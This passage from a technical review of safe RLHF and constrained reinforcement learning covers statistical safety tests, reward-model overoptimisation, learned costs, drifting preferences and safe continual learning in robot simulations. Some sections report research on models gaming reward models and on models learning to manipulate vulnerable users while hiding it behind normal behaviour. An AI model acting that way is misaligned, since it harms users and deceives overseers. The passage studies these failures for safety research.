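where τ is the limit. The factor K combines two error allowances, one for the small batch of answers in each training step and one for the later test. Chittepu and colleagues multiply the first by 4 and the second by 2, values that they chose by experiment. With batches of 128 answers, 4,000 test samples and a 10% error rate, K is about 0.5. If the costs have a standard deviation of 1.2 and the limit is zero, training then aims for a mean of −0.6 or lower. The test itself would accept a mean of about −0.03. The large reserve guards against a candidate that looks safe only on the data that shaped it.

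The final test applies a one-sided t-test to the costs of answers to new prompts. With m answers, the upper bound on the expected cost is

mean + t × (standard deviation / √m),

where t is about 1.65 for a 5% error rate and a large sample. Suppose the mean cost is −0.10, the standard deviation is 1.2 and the limit is zero.

| Answers tested | Error allowance | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
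| 1,000 | 0.06 | −0.04 | return the model |
| 200 | 0.14 | +0.04 | no solution found |

The measured mean is the same in both rows. In the second row, 200 answers are too few to establish that the model is safe, which does not mean it is unsafe. About 390 answers would be enough.

The t-test assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution, which is approximately true for large samples. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't require this assumption, but it does require limits on the possible costs. If costs can lie anywhere between −10 and 10, it would take about 60,000 answers to pass the same model. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use approximations like the t-test *quasi-Seldonian*. They advise against removing the "quasi" by assuming normality, as the HC-RLHF theorem does. With thousands of answers, the approximation is probably a minor source of error.

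### Results against Safe RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues trained three models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. To measure the failure rate, they ran HC-RLHF 30 times on the smallest model, with resampled training sets of 1,000 examples and a permitted error of 10%. No run returned an unsafe model. If the runs count as independent, zero failures in 30 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, so the result only just supports the 10% guarantee. Every candidate also passed the test, so the experiment shows that the cautious training worked, but not that the test would have rejected an unsafe model.

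A second experiment compared the two methods on LLaMA3.2-3B at five cost limits, with 4,000 prompts reserved for the test. Both produced a safe model at limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF did at −9 and −12. The experiment had one run per limit, too few to estimate how often either method fails.

The extra caution did not make the answers less helpful. A GPT-4-class model compared HC-RLHF's and Safe RLHF's answers to 100 new prompts. For LLaMA3.2-3B, the judging model rated HC-RLHF's answer more helpful 55 times and Safe RLHF's 30 times, with 15 ties. It rated HC-RLHF's answer more harmless 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times, with 25 ties, a lead close to what chance alone could produce. The results for Qwen2.5-3B were similar.

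### What a passed test leaves out

The test assumes the learned cost model is correct. If the cost model gives a low score to a dangerous kind of answer, more test prompts only make the wrong estimate more precise. The 30-run experiment has the same limitation because it also uses the learned costs to define an unsafe model.

In HC-RLHF, even the zero point of the cost is uncertain. The cost model learns from pairs of answers labeled by which is more harmful, and its training depends only on the difference between the two costs. Adding 0.2 to every cost would fit the labels equally well, but it would make the passing model in the example fail. Safe RLHF has extra training terms that push the costs of harmful answers up and those of harmless answers down, but HC-RLHF omits them.

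The limit also applies to the average cost. A model with a mean cost of −0.10 and a standard deviation of 1.2 passes, but if its costs are normally distributed, 47% of its answers have a positive cost, which Chittepu and colleagues count as harmful. A user who cares about the share of harmful answers could test that share directly, since the framework allows any g that the data can bound.

Finally, the guarantee requires the prompts in use to resemble the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues state that it weakens if harmful requests become more common or if users rephrase them to avoid detection. Suppose the average cost is −0.2 on ordinary prompts and 1.8 on prompts written to provoke harm. If 5% of prompts are written to provoke harm, the mean cost is −0.10. At 10% the mean reaches the limit of zero, and above 10% the same model exceeds it.

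*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) compared eight safe learning algorithms in simulated diabetes care, across three types of diabetes and three age groups. Policies that met their constraints in training often violated them on new patients.

### Tests that allow for drift

One remedy is to add an allowance for change. *InvEvolve* (2026), which uses language models to write rules for restocking inventory, compares each new rule with an existing one on past data. The new rule replaces the existing one only if it passes by a margin that covers the worst expected mismatch between those data and future use. The user has to know the size of this mismatch, which is as hard to predict as a variation budget.

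*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) calculates how much protection drift removes. Conformal prediction sets a warning threshold by ranking past examples, and guarantees that the warning misses at most a share ε of new failures if they come from the same distribution. If the distribution of failures moves by a distance d, on a scale from 0 to 1, then for a large sample the permitted share rises to

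ε + 2d − d².

If ε is 5%, a shift of 0.1 raises it to 24%. Only changes in the failures themselves affect the guarantee, so starting a robot farther from the obstacles may barely weaken it.

Reweighting can correct for a change whose form the designer knows. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for changes that the agent causes by adopting a new policy. The method caps how much more likely any action can become than it was under the old, safe policy. It uses data from the safe policy to find the highest cap that keeps the expected loss within the user's limit. The agent can then use a policy partway between the two, whereas a Seldonian test would accept or reject the new policy outright. The method still assumes that the environment stays the same.

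When we don't know how the environment has changed, the most direct solution is to collect new test data. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) does this for a power grid, where a controller decides which possible equipment failures it can safely leave unchecked. Its decisions change the state of the grid, so a threshold set on historical data may no longer be valid. The method instead checks a fresh sample from current operation. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) similarly tests a controller on runs that start from the conditions it will face in use. If none of 300 such runs enters a forbidden state, we can be 95% confident that the controller avoids forbidden states in at least 99% of runs under those conditions.

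A fresh sample describes conditions only at the time of collection, so tests must be repeated if conditions keep drifting. To keep the total chance of error at 5% over a year of weekly tests, each test can have only about a 0.1% chance of error. In the language-model example, this would raise the error allowance for 1,000 answers from 0.06 to 0.12, and the model with a mean cost of −0.10 would fail. The operator would need about 1,400 new answers every week to keep using that model, and could still miss a change that happened the day after a test.

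## Experiments with learned rewards and learned constraints

A statistical test such as HC-RLHF's can only check a language model against a learned cost. Developers fit that cost, and usually the reward, to people's comparisons of answers. A model trained to score well tends to produce answers that score better than they should. The most informative experiments therefore compare the learned scores with human judgement, or with a true cost not used in training.

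### From comparisons to scores

In a comparison, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The usual statistical model, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each answer a score r and assumes that

P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Raters choose answer A 73% of the time if it scores one point higher than the other answer, and 88% of the time if it scores two points higher. Training adjusts a neural network until its scores make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. For a cost model, raters pick the more harmful answer instead.

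The language model then learns to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty on its KL divergence from the initial model. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) doesn't use a separate reward model. It raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, using the language model's own probabilities as the reward.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measures the damage with two reward models. A "gold" model stands in for human raters, and a proxy learns from its choices. As training against the proxy continues, the gold reward first rises and then falls. For reinforcement learning, it follows

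R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). At 2.7 times that distance, all of the gain has gone. A KL penalty gave no measurable improvement in gold reward at a given distance, so in this setup it worked no better than stopping early.

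When to stop optimizing depends on how good the proxy is. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) therefore examines how far a model should move for a given number of comparisons.

Over-optimisation also occurs in training without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. Correcting for answer length, which such training tends to exploit, did not help and may have made over-optimisation worse.

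### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) was the first to combine reinforcement learning from human feedback with a constraint. Raters ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, and the labels set its zero point between harmless and harmful answers.

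Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as a cost of at most zero for every answer. Because that is hard to train for, they replaced it with a limit on the average:

maximise E[reward] subject to E[cost] + d ≤ 0,

where a larger d makes the limit stricter. They solved this problem with a primal-dual method. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a successor for models that handle images as well as text, gives the update for the Lagrange multiplier λ as

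log λ ← log λ + αλ(E[cost] + d).

The factor λ on the right makes a small multiplier grow slowly. With α = 0.1 and an excess of 1, λ takes about 10 updates to rise from 0.5 to 1, but about 1,000 from 0.01. If harmful requests became common after a long safe stretch, training would react late.

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. According to human raters, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The raters' preferences imply they would choose the final model over the original about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. Seven fixed penalty weights, from 0.01 to 100, all gave a worse balance between helpfulness and harmlessness than the adjustable multiplier did after one round.

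Part of the improvement over the three rounds probably came from better data, because from the second round on the researchers attacked the model themselves and added the successful prompts to the training set. The cost model agreed with the safety labels on 96% of test answers in the first round but on only 85% and 86% in the next two.

### A learned cost that is too low

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) checks whether a limit on learned cost also limits the true cost. The test uses a robot simulator because the true cost is available there, whereas nobody knows the true cost of a language model's answer. Li, Ruan and Geng adapted Safe RLHF's cost learning to six simulated robot tasks and compared it with a learner given the true costs and with their own method, PbCRL. The table gives average true costs over five training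 runs.

| Task | Limit | Trained on true costs | Safe RLHF's cost learning | PbCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 4.82 | 5.58 | 4.66 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 4.88 | 4.91 | 4.62 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5.03 | 5.89 | 4.85 |
| Goal | 20 | 20.70 | 26.97 | 18.50 |
| Push | 35 | 36.17 | 41.85 | 34.86 |
| Button | 40 | 38.25 | 50.78 | 37.51 |

Safe RLHF's cost learning exceeded the limit in five of the six tasks, by 12 to 35%. Li and colleagues attribute this to rare runs with very high costs, such as a collision that leads to further collisions. Suppose nine runs cost 10 each and a tenth costs 150. The average is 24, above a limit of 20. Comparisons and safety labels show only that nine runs are safe and the tenth is worse. A cost model could fit this data by assigning −1 to each safe run and +3 to the unsafe one. The average would then be −0.6, which would appear to meet the limit of zero.

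PbCRL pushes the learned cost of unsafe runs above a threshold δ, not just above zero. If this raised the unsafe run's cost to 10, the average would be 0.1 and the violation would be visible. In the tests, δ = 1 worked best during initial training, while δ = 2 made the robots too cautious. After initial training, PbCRL adjusts δ until the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the labelled share.

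However, that share does not determine the average cost. If the tenth run had cost 30 instead of 150, the labels would be identical but the average would be 12, well within the limit. PbCRL's results on these tasks are encouraging, but its correction is still a guess, though a good one, about the size of rare losses, and the method assumes the labels are correct. Costs also varied between training runs. On Push, the average was only 0.14 below the limit and the standard deviation was 3.13, so some of the trained policies probably exceeded the limit.

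In a smaller test on the language model Llama-3.2-1B, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, PbCRL had a harmlessness win rate of 82.1%, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF.

### What "certifiable" covers

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

E[reward] − λ · max(0, E[cost] − d).

On the two-speed machine, running fast more often adds 0.6 of reward per unit of cost. With λ = 1, this is worthwhile up to the limit and a net loss beyond it, so the best policy runs the machine fast exactly 30% of the time. An ordinary Lagrange multiplier cannot make this policy the only optimal one. If the penalty is too small, as with λ = 0.5, the best policy runs the machine fast every day.

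The certificate is a theorem that the policy maximising this objective earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit. If rewards lie between −R and R and λ is at least R/ε, its expected cost also exceeds the limit by at most ε. Both results follow because the best policy within the limit incurs no penalty, so the maximiser's penalty cannot be larger than its advantage in reward.

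That advantage can be as large as 2R, so the theorem actually needs λ ≥ 2R/ε. For example, take R = 1, ε = 0.1 and λ = 10. If the only safe answer has a reward of −1 and another has a reward of 1 and an excess cost of 0.19, the penalty of 1.9 is smaller than the advantage of 2. The maximiser then exceeds the limit by 0.19.

Doubling λ fixes this, but the theorem still does not cover the trained model. Training finds only an approximate maximum and adds a KL penalty that the theorem omits. Pandit and colleagues also chose λ by experiment instead of calculating it from R. Most importantly, the certificate applies to the average learned cost, and they state that their objective does not enforce safety for each answer. They nevertheless criticise Lagrangian methods for lacking such guarantees.

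CS-RLHF also replaces Safe RLHF's Bradley-Terry cost model with a classifier, which Pandit and colleagues trained on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe. Comparing two harmless answers forces a Bradley-Terry model to give one of them a higher cost, which can push that answer's cost above zero, the threshold for unsafe. Five answers produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. Safe RLHF's cost model rated only 94 of 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model as safe. The new classifier rated 786 as safe, and human experts confirmed 714 of those.

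The classifier also accepts some unsafe answers. It accepted 898 of 1,000 answers from the CS-RLHF model, and experts judged 56 of those 898 unsafe. A certificate based on this cost could therefore hold even though about 6% of the accepted answers were unsafe.

On 120 unseen *jailbreak* prompts, which disguise harmful requests to get past a model's training, 106 of CS-RLHF's answers counted as safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's. This result relies on the same cost model that was used to train CS-RLHF. Human comparisons on 1,172 prompts show a smaller advantage. Raters found CS-RLHF's answer less harmful 677 times and Safe RLHF's 455 times, with 40 ties. Against SACPO, a method that trains for helpfulness and safety in separate steps, CS-RLHF won 554 comparisons and lost 509, with 109 ties, a difference that could be due to chance.

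### Limiting more than the average

An average can hide rare but severe harm. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares a model's whole distribution of learned costs with a reference model's. Its method, RAD, sorts the costs of each model's answers, compares them rank by rank, and requires the total improvement to reach a set level. In the paper's tests, RAD's answers were less harmful than Safe RLHF's and about as helpful, and its advantage also held on a separate set of attack prompts.

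The basic version of this constraint ignores ranks where the new model is worse. Suppose every answer from the reference model has a cost of 1, while the new model's answers have a cost of 0 in 99% of cases and 100 in the rest. The total improvement is 0.99, so the new model meets a required level of 0.5 even though its worst 1% of answers are far worse than the reference model's. Chittepu and colleagues also allow weights on the ranks, and this model would fail if all the weight were on the worst 1%.

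### Applying the limit when the model answers

Retraining a model whenever the limit changes takes a lot of compute. An alternative is *best-of-N* selection, which generates N answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents LARA, a method that scores each answer by reward minus λ times cost. LARA chooses λ using a small set of calibration prompts and leaves the language model unchanged.

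The calibration uses the known solution of the constrained problem with a KL penalty of strength β. For a given λ, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp((reward − λ·cost)/β) and rescales. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, one with reward 2 and cost 1, the other with reward 1 and cost −1. With β = 1 and λ = 0, the first answer's share rises to 73%, and the average cost is 0.46. Raising λ to 0.5 makes reward − λ·cost equal for the two answers and brings the average cost to zero. The average cost never rises as λ increases, so a binary search finds the right λ.

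Best-of-N selection only approximates this policy. At λ = 0.49, the exact policy gives the riskier answer 50.5% of the time, but best-of-16 selection almost always gives it, because it only needs to appear once among the 16 candidates. The exact policy's guarantee on expected cost therefore may not hold for best-of-N selection. In experiments with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, however, the calibrated λ brought the average learned cost to the limit.

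Chittepu and colleagues bound the error in the estimated λ, but the bound is very loose. With rewards and costs between −1 and 1, β = 1, and a search over λ from 0 to 2, the bound would require more than 600 billion sampled answers per calibration prompt to limit the error to 0.1. They call LARA a heuristic when it is used with methods that steer the model word by word.

On 1,024 test prompts, Safe RLHF still had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, and LARA with best-of-N selection was the best method that left the model unchanged. This ranking was based on scores from the Safe RLHF project's reward and cost models. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers instead, changing λ from 0 to 2 made little difference to best-of-N. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini does not separate helpfulness and harmlessness well, since its ratings for them had a correlation of 0.73, compared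 with 0.13 for the learned models. That is plausible, but the learned judging models and LARA's own models both learned from the same kind of ratings, so they may share errors. Human ratings would help settle the question.

### How much pessimism recovers

Best-of-N selection also favours answers that the reward model overrates, especially when N is large. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) subtract a penalty for unfamiliar answers from the reward model's score. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, and the size of its error is the penalty.

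They tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on questions with known answers and trained the network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512, in percent.

| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
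| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty removed about 80% of the drop on GSM8K, half on BIG-Bench Hard and a quarter on MATH-500. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model worked better than using it with the penalty, so the penalty was not enough to make that reward model useful there.

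Familiarity may also reflect something simpler than quality, such as an answer's length or format. On one question, the reward model ranked a long wrong answer that ignored the required format first out of 1,000, and adding the penalty moved it down to 996th. On another, the penalty raised a short correct answer in the required format from 976th to first. A more accurate network gave worse results because it also reproduced the features of unusual answers. Yu and colleagues expect the method to work for safety too, but they did not test this. A harmful answer in a familiar style would probably receive a small penalty.

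PEPO, the pessimistic ensemble version of DPO by Barla and colleagues, is designed to reduce over-optimisation during training. Apart from a correction, the combined model gives each answer a probability proportional to the lowest that any ensemble member gives it. If one member gives three answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and another gives them 10%, 40% and 50%, the lowest values are 10%, 30% and 10%. Rescaling these to sum to 100% gives the second answer a probability of 60%, although neither member ranked it first.

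With ordinary DPO, the win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then fell sharply. With PEPO, it rose and levelled off, provided the ensemble had at least two or three members, depending on the model. Too many members lowered the win rate for two of the models because each member learned from less of the data. At their best points, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons with a Llama 8B model and 87.2% with Mistral-7B, while the better of two other pessimistic methods won 70.7% and 82.8%.

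PEPO's theorem offers little assurance for language models. The data it requires grows with the square of the number of possible answers, and a vocabulary of 32,000 words allows about 10⁴⁵⁰ answers of 100 words. The main experiments also used a faster word-by-word approximation that the theorem does not cover.

Pessimism can fail when the reward sources disagree too much. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on mathematics problems with eight automatic judges, of which six, three or one had the right answer. Their method, which spreads the policy over answers that different judges favour, did better than two pessimistic rules. One takes the lowest of the eight rewards, so if any judge is wrong, the right answer gets 0, the same as nonsense. The other subtracts the standard deviation from the mean. With three correct judges, the right answer scores 0.375 − 0.484 = −0.11, below the 0 for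 an answer that every judge rejects.

In their test on harder competition problems, they counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts was right. This measure suits a user who can check several answers, but it does not show that a single answer is more reliable.

### Preferences that change

These methods assume that people's preferences stay the same. Suppose raters preferred answer A to answer B in 80% of 900 old comparisons, but preferred B in 80% of 100 recent ones. A is preferred in 74% of the pooled comparisons, so training favours the outdated answer. If each old comparison counts a twentieth as much as a new one, A's weighted share falls to 39% and training favours B.

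*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes et al., 2024) builds this idea into DPO. Its non-stationary DPO multiplies each comparison's weight by γ for every time step since it was collected. With γ = 0.99 and the same number of new comparisons at every step, the total weight can never exceed that of 100 steps' worth of new comparisons. Choosing γ involves the same tradeoff between noise and drift as choosing the length of a sliding window. The method did better than training that ignored the dates when preferences drifted in simulation, and it lost no performance when preferences stayed the same. The simulations switched between existing reward models, so they show that the method can follow an artificial change but don't measure how quickly real preferences move.

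Discounting old ratings makes matters worse when the agent itself changes users' tastes, because those ratings are the only record of what users originally wanted. Suppose users rate a news app every day. They rate balanced news 0.6. They rate sensational news 0.3 for the first ten days, then 0.9 once they have grown to like it. Over a hundred days, balanced news earns 60 and sensational news earns 3 + 81 = 84, so an agent that maximises total ratings learns to change its users' tastes. By their original tastes, the sensational news was worth only 30. A limit on learned harm is vulnerable to the same influence if users also stop rating the content as harmful.

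In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) used an MDP in which the agent's actions can change the reward function. They compared eight definitions of what the agent should maximise, such as the user's initial preferences or the user's preferences at each moment. Every definition either allowed influence that users might not want or made the agent too cautious to be useful. More data would not solve this, because the disagreement is about whether the user's judgement should count from before or after their preferences change.

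Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. The models learned to manipulate users who gave manipulative responses high ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else, so the manipulation could easily be hidden in an average over all users.

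### Constraints inferred from demonstrations

When experts respect a constraint that nobody has written down, *inverse constrained reinforcement learning* tries to recover it from their behaviour. The designer supplies the reward function and a set of demonstrations, and the algorithm repeats two steps.

1. It trains a policy to maximise reward under its current guess at the constraint.
2. It finds states and actions that this policy uses but the experts avoid, and makes them more costly or forbids them.

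Methods that learn constraints from demonstrations assume that if experts give up reward, something must have prevented them from taking it. Suppose ten routes to a goal are equally good, and twenty demonstrations use only six of them. Without a constraint, the chance that all twenty would stay within those six routes is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. With three demonstrations, the chance would be 22%, so the unused routes might be safe. An algorithm that only makes the demonstrations as probable as possible would forbid every unused route, so designers usually add a penalty for each extra restriction.

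More demonstrations do not always identify the constraint. An expert who runs the two-speed machine fast on 30% of days may face a limit of 0.3, with a cost of 1 for a fast day and none for a slow one. The same behaviour fits a limit of 0.44 if a slow day has a cost of 0.2. The difference matters if the machine can also be switched off at zero cost, because the second explanation would then allow a policy that runs it fast on 44% of days and switches it off on the others. Under the first explanation, that policy would exceed the limit by almost half. Demonstrations also contain no evidence about dangerous places that offer no reward, because experts would avoid them anyway.

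In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Anwar and colleagues (2021) extended the approach to simulated robots with continuous movements, using a neural network to represent the constraint. They measured how much reward the trained policies earned and how often they broke the true constraint, which was hidden during training. They also applied the inferred constraint to robots with different bodies or goals. This is a harder test than imitation, because a new body or goal may lead a robot into places the original experts had no reason to visit. The learned constraints transferred in these experiments, but the researchers had chosen the true constraint themselves and could check the result against it, which is rarely possible with real experts. Li and colleagues add that good demonstrations are often expensive or impossible to collect, so they infer constraints from comparisons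 instead.

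## Experiments with simulated robots whose bodies or tasks change

A robot that loses a leg has to learn a new way of moving without breaking its safety limits. It should also remember the old way, in case someone repairs the leg. Neural networks often forget earlier skills, because training for new conditions overwrites the weights those skills depended on. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. The theorems about drifting constraints cover only small sets of states or linear models, so they do not apply to neural networks. Experiments can at least measure how often the robot breaks its limits, and in a simulator the violations do no harm.

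*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) compares eight algorithms on three simulated robots. Some algorithms limit cost, some reduce forgetting, and two try to do both.

### Missing legs and a coffee mug

The first robot, HalfCheetah, runs on one front leg and one back leg. It earns reward for speed, with a small deduction for large actions, and incurs a cost of 1 at every step in which it exceeds 3.21 metres per second. Every million steps, the researchers remove or restore legs, in this order: intact, no back leg, intact, no front leg, no back leg, intact, no front leg, intact.

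The second robot, Ant, crawls on four legs and has a speed limit of 2.62 metres per second. It follows the same schedule but loses both back legs or both front legs at once.

The third is a robot arm whose body stays the same while its task changes. It learns to turn off a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then goes through the three tasks again, with two million steps for each. A coffee mug stands at a random spot between the arm and its goal. The cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees. The episode continues after the mug falls, and each step the mug spends on its side adds 90 to the total cost.

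Coursey and colleagues trained each algorithm with five random seeds. They measured reward over the last 20 episodes of a task or, for the arm, the success rate. Total cost is the sum of costs during training on a task, divided by the number of times the robot encountered that task. Forgetting is the drop in reward between the end of one visit to a task and the start of the next, as a share of the reward gained through learning.

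These experiments simplify the problem by telling the algorithms when each change happens and by using soft constraints, which limit expected cost but allow individual violations. Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025) report in an earlier paper, *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods*, that a single policy could handle changes in mass or friction. They therefore made the problem harder by using damage severe enough to require relearning, so the amount of forgetting in these benchmarks may not be typical of gradual wear.

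### How the algorithms limit cost and forgetting

The baseline is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that improves the policy in small steps and ignores cost. Three of the other algorithms add a cost limit, which the researchers set at 25.

*Constrained policy optimisation* (CPO) searches for the best policy close to the current one whose predicted cost is within the limit. PPO-Lag penalises violations and adjusts the penalty weight according to the accumulated excess cost. CPPO-PID also takes into account the latest excess and any rise in cost, so it can react sooner when a robot loses a leg and its cost jumps.

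*Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) reduces forgetting by penalising changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. It minimises

loss on the current task + (k/2) × sum over i of Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value at the end of an earlier task, and k sets the strength of the penalty. The importance Fᵢ measures how strongly that weight affected the probabilities of the robot's actions. With k = 10, moving a weight of importance 4 by 0.5 adds 5 to the loss, while the same move for a weight of importance 0.1 adds only 0.125. Training can still change the second weight easily.

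*Safe EWC* combines this penalty with a reward of r − 5c, where r is the original reward and c is the cost. For HalfCheetah, speeding would increase this reward only if it made the robot more than 5 metres per second faster, ignoring the deduction for large actions.

The other new method, *CF-EWC*, changes the importance of each weight and leaves the reward as it is. It divides each recorded step's contribution by c + 1, so a step at illegal speed counts half as much as a safe one. This is meant to let the network forget unsafe behaviour more easily. But the method doesn't push the network towards safe behaviour, and its costs were about as high as those of EWC alone.

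The eighth algorithm, experience replay, mixes old and new data in each update. Its reward on HalfCheetah was less than a quarter of PPO's, and it ran out of memory on the other two benchmarks.

### Results on the three robots

The table gives averages over the five seeds and all the tasks in each benchmark.

| Algorithm | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah cost | Ant reward | Ant cost | Arm success | Arm cost |
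|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 7,368 | 3,282 | 9,181 | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 496 | 2,709 | 886 | 85% | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 831 | 2,676 | 1,010 | 12% | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 577 | 2,689 | 801 | 1% | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 6,423 | 3,645 | 11,062 | 88% | 130,253 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 393 | 2,690 | 312 | 14% | 25,014 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 6,294 | 3,740 | 11,209 | 79% | 126,259 |

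The clearest result is on Ant, where Safe EWC's cost was 97% lower than PPO's and its reward was 18% lower. The standard deviation of its cost was 66, and CPPO-PID's cost was 801 with a standard deviation of 83, so the difference between the two is unlikely to be due to chance. Coursey and colleagues had found similar costs for Safe EWC on Ant in 2025, with different settings. CPO's results on Ant are identical in the two papers, so they count as only one test of that algorithm. On HalfCheetah, Safe EWC's standard deviation of 452 is larger than its average cost, and its slightly lower cost than CPO's could be due to chance.

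No algorithm did well on the arm. Those that completed most of the tasks often tipped the mug, and those with low costs rarely completed a task. Costs also varied widely, with standard deviations of 245,724 for PPO and 92,071 for CPO, partly because of differences between tasks. On the button task, plain PPO succeeded every time and had the lowest average cost of all seven algorithms, at 4,296, while Safe EWC succeeded 39% of the time with a cost of 42,172. This reversal isn't visible in the table's averages because PPO's cost on the tap task was 289,831.

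The settings may explain some of the failures on the arm. Coursey and colleagues kept the limit of 25 because a tilt of 25 degrees seemed acceptable. But CPO and the two Lagrangian methods apply the limit to the cost summed over an episode, so a single step at 25 degrees reaches it. Safe EWC's cost weight of 5 causes a similar problem. It came from the 2025 experiments, where it made the largest cost about as important as the largest reward. On the arm, the same weight gives a penalty of 450 per step for a fallen mug, but at most 5 for speeding.

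The totals can be used to rank the algorithms, but each total covers a whole visit to a task, so it does not show how often an episode stayed within the limit of 25.

### Does remembering make the robot safer?

Safe EWC combines EWC with a cost penalty, but no experiment tested the penalized reward, r − 5c, without EWC. The available comparisons suggest that most of Safe EWC's benefit came from the penalty. Adding EWC alone to PPO raised the cost on Ant from 9,181 to 11,062. On HalfCheetah, it left forgetting unchanged at 0.242, while Safe EWC lowered forgetting to 0.180. This reduction could also come from the penalty, since a robot that has learned to run slowly has less speed to lose. On Ant, forgetting was slightly higher with Safe EWC (0.051) than with PPO (0.022).

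One ablation moved the cost penalty from the reward to the training loss, and costs rose to 6,423. Coursey and colleagues suggest that the penalty was too weak compared with the other terms, but it more likely had no effect at all. Every figure for this variant, including the standard deviations, is identical to that for PPO with EWC, whereas even a weak penalty would have changed the results slightly. A recorded cost is a fixed number, so adding it to the loss does not change how training updates the weights.

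The forgetting scores cover only reward or success, so the evidence that robots forget *safe* behaviour comes from plots of cost around the moment of change. CPO's cost jumped when the arm moved from the tap to the button, although the rule about the mug stayed the same. It jumped again when the arm returned to the button task, which CPO had already learned. Safe EWC's cost didn't jump, but this may be partly because its arm completed few tasks and so had fewer chances to hit the mug.

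Reward forgetting on HalfCheetah was highest for CPO, at 0.588, and no higher for CPPO-PID than for plain PPO. A cost limit therefore does not always make forgetting worse. Coursey and colleagues suggest that adapting an ordinary safe learner may be enough when the dynamics change gradually.

*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a survey, describes a related method by Josifovski and colleagues. The method first trains a policy under varied simulated conditions, then combines safe reinforcement learning with a penalty for changing important weights. In robot experiments, it reduced forgetting and kept average costs under control in the conditions tested.

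### Working out what has changed

An agent can infer the current conditions and plan for them instead of storing every skill in one set of weights. *Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced CASRL, an early method of this kind. CASRL predicts each next state with two models. A *prior model*, trained in a simulator without disturbances, makes a first prediction, and a second model corrects it using what has happened so far in the episode.

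The agent simulates many action sequences 20 steps ahead and heavily penalises any that might lead to an unsafe state. It checks safety with the corrected prediction and again with the prior model alone. The second check matters most early in training, when the corrections are still unreliable. Unsafe events are rare, so CASRL also gives them priority in the training data. This made its predictions more accurate in unsafe regions without making them less accurate elsewhere.

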